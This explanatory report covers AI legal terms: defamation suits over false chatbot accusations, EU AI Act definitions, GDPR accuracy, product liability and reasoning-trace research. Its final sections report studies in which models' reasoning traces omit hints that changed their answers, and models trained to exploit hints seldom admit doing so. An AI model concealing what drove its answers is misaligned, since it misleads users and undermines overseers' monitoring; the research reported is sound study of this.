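Starbuck's suit against Google has got further, though as a public figure he has the harder test to meet. Judge Adams refused to dismiss it in July 2026, so it moved to the evidence stage. His earlier suit, against Meta, ended without a ruling in August 2025, when he settled and agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI.

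Adams and Cason differ on disclaimers mostly because they ruled at different stages. Cason had Riehl's testimony about what he had read and believed, while Adams had only the complaint and would not assume that every reader had seen a warning. If Starbuck can produce a reader who believed the accusations, the first ground of *Walters* will not apply to his case. He also says that he told Google about the false statements and that they continued, which puts his case among Quinn Emanuel's harder ones.

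The Munich ruling casts doubt on another defence available to American companies, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for material that comes from somebody else. Google made a similar argument in Munich, claiming that it was only displaying other people's information. The argument failed because the accusations did not appear on anyone else's page, and an American judge could find the same in the Wolf River case.

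### A duty to avoid "careless speech"

All these cases concern false statements about somebody who can sue. Most false output, like the campus information in Hangzhou, is not about a particular person, and the loss from any one instance is too small to justify a lawsuit.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, of the Oxford Internet Institute, use the term "careless speech" in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) for output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. One wrong date in a student's essay does little damage, but they worry that millions of such errors could gradually degrade what people know and make it more uniform.

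They looked for an existing duty of truth in European human rights law, the EU's AI Act, its rules for online platforms and its product liability law, and found only limited duties in particular sectors. They propose a general duty that would require providers to reduce careless speech and align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. They base this duty partly on the German autocomplete ruling of 2013. Two years after their proposal, the Munich judges built on the same ruling and went beyond it, but only to protect companies whose reputations were at stake.

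Unlike "hallucination", "careless" describes conduct, specifically the developer's, since software cannot take care or fail to. The word suits fault-based law well, where a plaintiff has to prove carelessness. But it could mislead people, because calling all false output careless assumes that the company failed to take reasonable care, which Cason and the Hangzhou judges each insisted on examining in the case before them.

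The usual objection to such a duty is that somebody has to decide what is true. The White House order requiring "truth-seeking" models makes this worry plausible, since the same administration describes the order's target as "woke AI". The proposal would leave the decision about what is true to democratic processes, but elected governments have their own political views about history and science. In the United States, a general duty would also face a constitutional obstacle, because free speech protection covers much false speech about public matters.

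A second objection is feasibility. The Hangzhou judges thought developers cannot currently check the accuracy of every answer, and a law requiring this might leave only the largest companies able to comply. This counts against a duty to give correct answers, but much less against a duty to take precautions, which is closer to what Wachter and colleagues want.

A regulator could avoid some of the trouble with a narrower rule that requires a model to decline to answer, or to express doubt, when its own repeated answers disagree. An inspector could enforce the rule without deciding what is true, by asking the same question twenty times and counting the different answers. The rule would have applied to the guesses about Kalai's birthday, but perhaps not to the Munich accusations, which came up in similar form on three different days.

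## The EU's words: "infers", "autonomy" and "hallucinate"

Wachter and colleagues looked for a duty of truth in several European laws, including the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on uses that it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others alone. These rules apply only to software that counts as an "AI system", which depends mostly on whether the software "infers".

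Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after release. For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in draft in February and in final form on July 29, split this definition into seven elements. Most of them exclude little, since every program runs on a machine and nearly any output can influence something.

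The fines give companies reason to care where the line falls. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that they reach 7 percent of annual worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3 percent for breaches of the high-risk rules.

### A phrase with many descendants

The wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that agrees on common policy standards. Its 2019 definition described a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". According to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD approved a new definition on November 8, 2023, and observers already expected the EU to adopt it. The new text introduced "infers", dropped "human-defined" and allowed objectives to be implicit.

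That last change has a decent technical reason. A model trained on human ratings may behave as if its objective were to agree with the user, even though nobody wrote that objective down. But the old wording mentioned people and the new wording mentions only the system, so anyone who worries that AI vocabulary hides the humans could point to this change. The edit matters little in the EU, because the Act assigns duties by name to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In 2020 the US Congress adopted wording close to the old version, so the main federal definition still mentions human-defined objectives.

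On the OECD's page, a second sentence adds only that AI systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are. The EU moved that observation into the definition, and the Commission now treats autonomy as a necessary condition.

California adopted the phrase in 2024 with Assembly Bill 2885, which put one definition of artificial intelligence into several of the state's codes. The definition covers a system that varies in its level of autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs".

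The phrase appears again in the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Sue Rezin introduced on February 4. Its definition of AI leaves out autonomy and adaptiveness. It also refers to "explicit and implicit objectives" where the OECD has "or", so a defendant could argue that a system with only explicit objectives isn't AI. That probably wouldn't matter, because the bill defines a chatbot as an AI system, "software program, or technological application" that simulates human-like interaction, so even a scripted chatbot that infers nothing would count.

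Under the bill, a business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative could not disclaim liability for "materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory, or harmful information" that causes a user demonstrable harm. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not be a defence. For financial and similar losses, the business could avoid liability by correcting the information and curing the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. The bill does not use the word "hallucinate". It would also leave out most developers, because it exempts third parties that license their technology to the business running the chatbot.

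| Text | Where "autonomy" appears | What depends on "infers" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, 2023 | In a separate remark | Nothing directly, since the definition binds nobody |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | In the definition, as a condition | Whether most of the Act applies |
| California, 2024 | In the definition | Which systems fall under several state laws |
| Illinois bill, 2026 | Nowhere | Almost nothing |

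### How little "autonomy" excludes

The AI Act sets a far lower threshold for autonomy than everyday English, in which an autonomous machine is something like a driverless car. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes autonomy as only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission reads this as excluding systems that people operate entirely by hand. Software has enough autonomy if it produces an output that no human specified exactly, even if somebody has to type in every input, so an email spam filter easily qualifies.

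Greater autonomy does not reduce anyone's responsibility under the Act. The Commission advises providers to consider a system's autonomy when they plan human oversight and other precautions, so advertising a product as highly autonomous mostly gives a company more precautions to plan.

Adaptiveness excludes even fewer systems. The Commission takes it to mean "self-learning capabilities" that change a system's behaviour during use. Under the Act, an AI system "may exhibit" adaptiveness, so a system without it can still qualify. The scope of the definition therefore depends almost entirely on "infers".

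### What counts as inferring

The verb "infer" has several technical meanings. To statisticians, it means drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Machine-learning engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model. An international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises".

The Commission reads "infers how to" as referring to the building of a system, in which it derives its outputs through AI techniques. Engineers call most of this work training, not inference. Recital 12 names two kinds of technique. In machine learning, a system learns from data how to achieve an objective. In "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", people encode knowledge and the software draws conclusions from it. According to the recital, inferring "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning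 or modelling", and systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" are excluded.

Suppose a small lender keeps a spreadsheet of past loans. To keep the arithmetic short, it has only five rows.

| Monthly payment as a share of income | Payments missed over two years |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 30% | 3 |
| 40% | 7 |
| 50% | 8 |

The lender uses the spreadsheet's built-in function for linear regression, which finds the straight line that fits the points best. The result is:

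expected missed payments = 0.2 × (payment as a percentage of income) − 2

An applicant whose payment would take 35 percent of her income gets a forecast of 5 missed payments. The lender refuses anyone with a forecast above 4, so it refuses her. Under the formula, this cutoff means the lender refuses everyone whose payment would exceed 30 percent of income.

A second lender has never analysed its records. Its manager thinks 30 percent is about as much as people can afford, and types in a rule to refuse anyone above that. The two spreadsheets give the same result for every applicant.

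On a plain reading of recital 12, only the first lender uses an AI system, because its software derived a model from data, while the second follows a rule that a person made up. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the first lender would need risk management, checks on its data, technical documentation and human oversight. The second would need none of these under the Act, although the woman who was refused has the same complaint against either lender.

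The Commission, however, seems to exclude the first lender's system as well. It lists linear and logistic regression among methods that can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". Logistic regression, which lenders use widely, is a close relative of linear regression that forecasts a probability. The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a method is basic, and the line-fitting method used here dates from 1805. It also excludes any system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning.

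| What the lender uses | Recital 12, read plainly | Commission's guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager's 30 percent rule | Not AI | Not AI |
| The fitted line | AI | Apparently not AI |
| A neural network trained on past loans | AI | AI, unless a basic rule does just as well |
| 200 lending rules written by experts, with software that combines them | Unclear | AI |

Under the third row, a lender whose neural network predicts no better than the fitted line could argue that the network is not AI, so rules that apply to a good model might not apply to a poor one.

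### Criticism of the line

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, objected the day after the draft came out. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the passage on regression concerns only systems that speed up mathematical optimisation, such as software that allocates satellite bandwidth. The Commission contrasts these with systems that adjust their "decision making models", and ICCL thinks a regression used to decide who gets public benefits belongs in that second group. On this reading, the first lender is covered after all.

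ICCL also finds a contradiction in the Commission accepting that regression infers but denying that it goes beyond basic data processing, since Recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as what goes beyond such processing. The recital lists "learning, reasoning or modelling" as alternatives, so any one should be enough, and fitting a line is modelling in the ordinary sense. ICCL calls the reasoning behind the test of how long a method has been in use "bizarre".

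These objections seem right about the text. The Commission's difficulty is that a literal reading would classify two centuries of ordinary statistics as AI. Data Protection Report suggests that the emphasis on old methods may reflect a wish to regulate technologies whose risks people do not yet understand. That would be a sensible aim, but the risk to a refused applicant comes from the refusal, and old methods can also lead to unfair refusals.

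The same commentary notes that recital 12 excludes rules written by people but includes expert systems, whose rules people also write. The Commission's examples show the same tension. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that works by searching through possible moves. The commentary concludes that simple rules seem to be excluded and complex ones included, with no clear boundary between them.

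The law firm Linklaters, in a note in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, doubts that this matters much, because the Act regulates a few narrow uses and the sophisticated technology they require will usually be AI on any definition. That is true for most products. Credit scoring is an exception, because the use is highly regulated but the technology can be a formula that fits in one spreadsheet cell.

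The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "infers" means. A lender that relies on the Commission's reading therefore takes a risk, though probably a small one until a regulator or a refused applicant challenges it.

The word "infers" helps determine which software the AI Act covers. Companies have an interest in a demanding reading that excludes ordinary software, while campaigners have an interest in a looser one. This reverses the usual quarrel, in which campaigners accuse companies of making software sound cleverer than it is. The dispute provides no evidence that the human-like verb helped companies avoid blame.

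### "Hallucinate", in quotation marks

The word "hallucination" does not appear in the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024. Recital 110 comes closest, mentioning the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as a risk from the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind the leading chatbots. Providers of those models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

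The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, to explain what this involves. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support that month, and Meta announced it would not sign.

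Independent experts drafted the relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An appendix lists "model propensities", defined as inclinations or tendencies to show certain behaviours. The fourth is a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources. The drafters put the quotation marks around "hallucinate", and also around "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", presumably to use the words without endorsing what they imply about a machine. They put none around "manipulate" and "deceive", although deceiving implies a mind at least as much as hallucinating does. CSET's summary of the list gives "tendency to hallucinate" without the marks.

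The chapter's glossary has no entry for "hallucinate", but it defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This definition is based on the effect on people and doesn't require intent. A chatbot might meet it by telling thousands of users the same false story about someone, but might not if it invented a different story each time.

A signatory has to do less about hallucination than its place on the list suggests. Suppose a provider finds that one in 10,000 answers from its new model contains a false claim that a named person committed a crime.

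- The provider compiles a list of risks that the model might pose to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters give "false content" as an example of what to consider, so the accusations should get at least this far.
- It then examines the nature and sources of each risk, and the tendency to "hallucinate" is one of the possible sources.
- It decides whether the risk is systemic. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.
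- If it is systemic, the provider writes scenarios, tests the model, sets its own limits for what is acceptable, reduces the risk where necessary and holds back the model until the risk falls within those limits.

False accusations could fail the third step. Weaker models make them too, so a provider can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. One reply is that the danger grows with capability, as OpenAI's warning about users who trust a more truthful model implies. But the chairs who led the drafting have urged the Commission to apply these obligations only to risks specific to the frontier, which favours the provider.

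Signatories must always assess four risks, regardless of this filter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation involves the "strategic distortion" of beliefs, and a false sentence produced with no aim is hard to call strategic.

Even a provider that drops the risk has to describe the model's propensities in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and keep detailed records for at least ten years. These duties may be the Code's most useful contribution to liability. "Hallucination" can suggest a lapse in one conversation, whereas "propensity" describes a standing feature of the product, and the company's own records would show that it knew about that feature. The public may never see this evidence, since signatories need to publish only summaries, and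 only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

### "Accuracy" in the AI Act

The Act's term for the opposite of hallucination is "accuracy". *Article 15* requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, of July 8, 2026, amended the Act so that the article applies from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

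Neither the article nor its recitals set a numerical threshold for "appropriate". The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks, and providers must declare a system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. A hospital would therefore get some of the information that Texas made Pieces disclose after the fact.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) stresses that the requirement comes with duties on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. In most cases, providers assess their own compliance and document it.

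None of this would have helped the people in the court cases so far. Neither Google's AI Overviews nor ChatGPT is a high-risk system when someone asks it about a publisher or a radio host, so Article 15 sets no standard for those answers. Li, Yi and Chen, who work on technology law in Glasgow and Sheffield, argue in *Accuracy paradox* (2026) that the law demands accuracy where oversight already exists and omits it where people are most exposed. Their examples of legal document summaries and answers to health questions support this better than their example of CV evaluation, because the Act lists software for selecting job applicants as high-risk.

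They also write that the Code's list of systemic risks omits hallucination. That is correct for the four risks every signatory must assess, but the Code also names hallucination as a possible source of other systemic risks. Xu's Glasgow thesis comparing the EU with China, *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle* (2026), comes to a similar overall view, that both cover hallucination under general AI rules and neither has a targeted response.

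### "Accurate" personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, has a much broader reach. It requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and lets people demand that an organisation correct false data about them. These rules apply whether or not the organisation uses AI, and whether or not the use is high-risk.

A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it generated a story that he had murdered his children. The privacy group noyb complained to a regulator that the output was inaccurate personal data. Such a complaint does not depend on whether the error was a hallucination, because someone can compare the story with the man's life and see that it is false.

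Correcting it is harder than correcting a wrong birthday in a bank's records, because a language model has no entry to change. IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* reports the Hamburg data protection authority's position that language models do not store information about people in discrete, retrievable records. Applying the accuracy requirement to them in the traditional way may therefore be neither feasible nor appropriate. Even if this is right about the model, the duty can still apply to the output. The company can filter out the sentence before it reaches anybody, without finding where it came from.

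A task force of European data protection authorities reported in May 2024 that telling users about ChatGPT's unreliability is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle, because people are likely to take the answers as true anyway. In Georgia, OpenAI's warnings helped it win, but Cason was considering what one reader believed. Data protection law concerns what the company did with somebody's data.

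According to Li and colleagues, the Swedish authority goes further and recommends specific precautions against hallucination, including connecting the model to reliable documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. The GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so a list like this could eventually define what is reasonable. That test would resemble negligence law in the United States, where a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

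The law's main limit is that it protects only human beings. The Munich publishers and Wolf River Electric are companies, so the accuracy principle would not have covered the accusations against them.

### Can a rule about accuracy miss the harm?

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Beyond Accuracy*, the preprint of the same article. They think regulators have the wrong target and that pressing for accuracy can do harm, which they call the accuracy paradox.

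They warn, much as OpenAI does, that people may check a more accurate system less. They also argue that a chatbot can flatter a user, present one side of a dispute as the consensus, or slip a product recommendation into a factual reply without saying anything false, so a rule that tests for false statements will miss all of these. They add that developers who fear penalties for inaccuracy may steer their models toward safe, mainstream answers and squeeze out minority views.

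The second part depends heavily on their definition. Their table of hallucinations has seven categories, which include invented facts and sources but also excessive praise, a deferential tone and oversimplification. A rule about accuracy will not catch all of these, because a deferential tone is not an inaccuracy. Few judges or engineers use "hallucination" so broadly, and the problem the authors describe, chatbots that mislead people with true statements, would be easier to discuss under its own name. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques, but the authors argue convincingly that the ban is too narrow because it requires significant harm.

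Greater trust can cancel out a gain in accuracy. Suppose a system gets 20 answers out of 100 wrong, and users check 60 percent of its answers and catch every error in those. Eight errors get through. If the developer halves the error rate to 10, but users trust the system more and check only 10 percent of its answers, nine errors get through, so the more accurate system does slightly more harm.

This effect has a limit. In the example, users left 40 percent of the answers unchecked at the start, so the unchecked share can grow to at most 2.5 times its original size. If the developer cuts the error rate by a larger factor, to below 8 in 100, fewer errors get through even if users stop checking altogether. The paradox is therefore a danger of modest improvements in systems that people used to check carefully. It is a weak argument against large improvements, or against any improvement where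 nobody was checking before.

Li and colleagues do not oppose better accuracy, but they also want rules that add other safeguards, such as making models express uncertainty. OpenAI's researchers agree with them on that. A regulator could reasonably ask a provider for the error rate and the share of errors that users catch, the two figures that matter with AI-made medical scans.

### "Defective" products that "continue to learn"

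A fourth EU term, "product", helps determine who pays when AI causes harm. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The Hangzhou judges, by contrast, classed a chatbot as a service.

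Unlike the AI Act, a directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until the same date to pass them. If a country is late, its judges have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person normally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and never mentioned software, though a substantial later modification can bring a product under the new rules.

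A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to "continue to learn" or acquire new features after release. The legislators explain in a recital that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The human-like verb "learn" therefore counts against the manufacturer, who cannot argue in defence that the product taught itself the behaviour.

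Most chatbots do not quite learn in this sense, because their underlying model stays fixed until the developer changes it. But developers change these models often, and the directive also holds manufacturers responsible for defects caused by updates under their control. So liability should seldom depend on whether an update counts as learning.

Warnings protect manufacturers less than they did in Georgia or Hangzhou. The legislators wrote that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers may not exclude their liability by contract. A manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some countries may restrict this defence. The defence would probably fail for hallucination, because the industry has been publishing papers about the problem for years.

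Claimants also get help with proof. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, which might include its records of a model's "propensities". If a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it is defective. A medical tool that doesn't meet Article 15 could well be presumed defective on this basis once that article applies.

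The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss.

The legislators set the other limit by stating that information is not a product. They probably had in mind a 2021 judgment of the Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper. Its health column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the physical newspaper.

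If a chatbot gave the same advice, the manufacturer would call it information. The reader would reply that software generated the advice, and that software is a product. The reader's argument seems stronger, because the defect would lie in how the software works, whereas the newspaper had no physical defect. But no court has decided the point under the new directive. Calling the error a "hallucination" would, if anything, help the reader, since the word suggests that the machine malfunctioned.

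The table compares the EU's wordings in two cases, a chatbot that falsely accuses a named man of murder and a hospital tool that gives a wrong dose and injures a patient.

| EU wording | False accusation | Wrong dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hallucinate" (Code of Practice) | Counts only if the provider finds a systemic risk | Counts only if the provider finds a systemic risk |
| "Appropriate level of accuracy" (AI Act) | Does not apply to a general chatbot | Applies from August 2028 if the tool is a high-risk medical device |
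| "Accurate" personal data (GDPR) | Applies | Applies only if the error is in the patient's own data |
| "Defective" (Product Liability Directive) | Applies only if he suffers recognised psychological harm | Applies if the court treats the output as part of the product |

If the chatbot accuses a company instead of a man, none of the four gives it a claim for damages. The company would have to rely on national law, as the publishers did in Munich.

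## "Reasoning": what the word promises and what the law asks

Developers use the term "reasoning model" for a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, counts as the first. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, and many products show users some version of it under a label such as "Thinking".

Calling a system a "reasoning" model can lead people to expect that it can solve problems that take reasoning and that its trace shows how it reached its answer. The first can be true without the second, just as a student can get a sum right but hand in working she didn't use. A person who was refused a loan cares mostly about the trace, because she wants to know why the bank refused her.

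### Training that checks only the answer

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how developers make these models, using DeepSeek's R1 as their main example. The developers start with an ordinary language model and give it many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises. The model generates several attempts at each problem, each consisting of intermediate text followed by an answer. The program checks the answer, but typically nobody checks the intermediate text. The developers then adjust the model so that attempts ending in right answers become more likely.

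Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. One attempt reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408". Another reads "17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408". The second attempt's errors cancel out, so it earns the same reward as the first. Errors rarely cancel, so over millions of problems the training should favour steps that help, but it does not require the steps to be correct or even readable.

R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek's R1, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek trained the released version on extra material to make the traces easier to read, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that this made its answers less accurate. Readable English in a trace is therefore partly the result of a product decision.

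The intermediate text helps the model get answers right, which nobody in this debate disputes. A model that answers at once can do only a fixed amount of computation, while one that writes steps first can do more and use its earlier text as input. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that the type of network behind these models can solve a strictly larger class of problems if it writes intermediate steps.

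### Can the systems solve problems that take reasoning?

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared reasoning models with similar standard models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed.

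On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest ones. The Apple researchers concluded that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limits as standard models, but at a higher level of difficulty.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, appeared the same month. It objects that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers too long for the models to print. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes at least 32,767 moves, although a program of a few lines can generate them all. The reply argues that such tests cannot "distinguish reasoning from typing". The first objection is decisive for the unsolvable puzzles, but the second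 explains only failures on very long solutions.

The dispute has since become outdated. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

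There are other results of this kind. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November. In papers dated December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it in a finer, "smooth" sense. Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

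These results involved different amounts of human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Either way, AI systems can produce long chains of valid deduction. Kempt and Lavie (January 2026) discuss Felin and Holweg's argument that language models cannot achieve strict deduction because they have no causal understanding of the world. That claim is now hard to maintain, at least about what the systems produce.

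*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, published two months before the Riemann proof, concludes that models are still less robust than people and worse at applying what they have learned to new problems. That could still be true, since a system can prove a famous theorem and also fail a simple puzzle worded in an unusual way. A buyer who hears "reasoning" may assume that a system's abilities are as even as a person's usually are, and they may not be.

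The proofs provide almost no evidence about whether traces accurately describe how a model reached its answer. Lean checks the finished proof, so nobody had to believe the model's description of how it got there. Alpöge did not publish a readable version because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. OpenAI gave two arguments against the smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) points out that only one of them has a Lean proof and jokes that the other may be nonsense. Mathematicians can take this attitude because they have a checker, but a lender or a benefits office has nothing comparable.

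### Does the trace show how the system got there?

Researchers usually test this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a wrong answer, such as a line claiming that a professor prefers option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with two models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces disclosed it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints. The models exploited hints more, but their traces mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

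Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The main results leave out one kind, which only reordered the options and seldom changed an answer. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the attempts. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace openly depended on the hint. It found that 69.7 percent did, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was not clearly higher for larger models.

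Young also used a second method, which searched the traces for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. The two methods disagree a good deal:

| What the hint claimed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
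| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data on the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap for the professor probably comes from traces that mention the professor's view, claim to set it aside, and then reach it through another argument. The phrase search counts such a trace as disclosing the hint, while a judge asking whether the argument depends on the hint may not. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8 percent of hints in Young's study and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard of disclosure. A "faithfulness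 rate" therefore means little unless it is reported with the kind of hint and the method of judging.

By Claude's count, traces least often mentioned the influence of an earlier answer or an expert's opinion. These influences are also the most likely in an office, where a file may contain a previous decision or a note from a senior colleague.

The answer users see is often less informative than the trace. By Young's keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the traces mentioned the hint in some way, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that the hint was mentioned only in the trace in 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases. Young describes the models as suppressing the information, but his prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so a model that answers "B" has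 not necessarily hidden anything. Either way, the effect on the person reading the answer is the same. Kambhampati and colleagues add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show at most summaries of the traces from their main products.

Other researchers have looked for the problem without planting a misleading hint. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning steps in these pairs were about 96 percent as similar to each other as those in pairs where the answer stayed the same, and only GPT-4o's steps changed significantly along with its answer. A similarity measure can miss a single decisive "not", so this evidence is suggestive at best.

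*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines solutions that contain a plainly illogical step. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a separate session to grade its own solutions, it flagged all 13 questions where people had confirmed such a step. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so it may simply grade harshly.

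These experiments are limited because most use exam questions, and a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case it has nothing to disclose. Still, in every version of the test, a substantial share of traces leave out something that changed the answer.

### What to call the steps

Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University object to the phrase "reasoning trace". They argue that the intermediate text helps the model but need not mean anything to a reader, and that calling it reasoning or thinking gives people false confidence in the answer.

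*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports an experiment with models trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search program solved it, and the solution. For some models, the researchers swapped all the records, so that each maze came with the record for a different one. These models found paths about as well as models trained only on correct records. Models trained on a mix of the two did somewhat worse. This suggests that the models needed intermediate text with a consistent pattern, and that its content mattered little.

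Results from small models that only solve mazes may not apply to commercial chatbots, so the same group also trained general models from the Llama and Qwen families to answer questions. Models that learned from wrong steps paired with right answers did better than those that learned from right steps.

In another study by the group, Palod and colleagues showed people an AI answer that they could not check themselves, either alone or with its trace or a summary of the trace. The trace and the summary both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. This finding matters more for liability than the maze results do, because it concerns how people act on what a company shows them.

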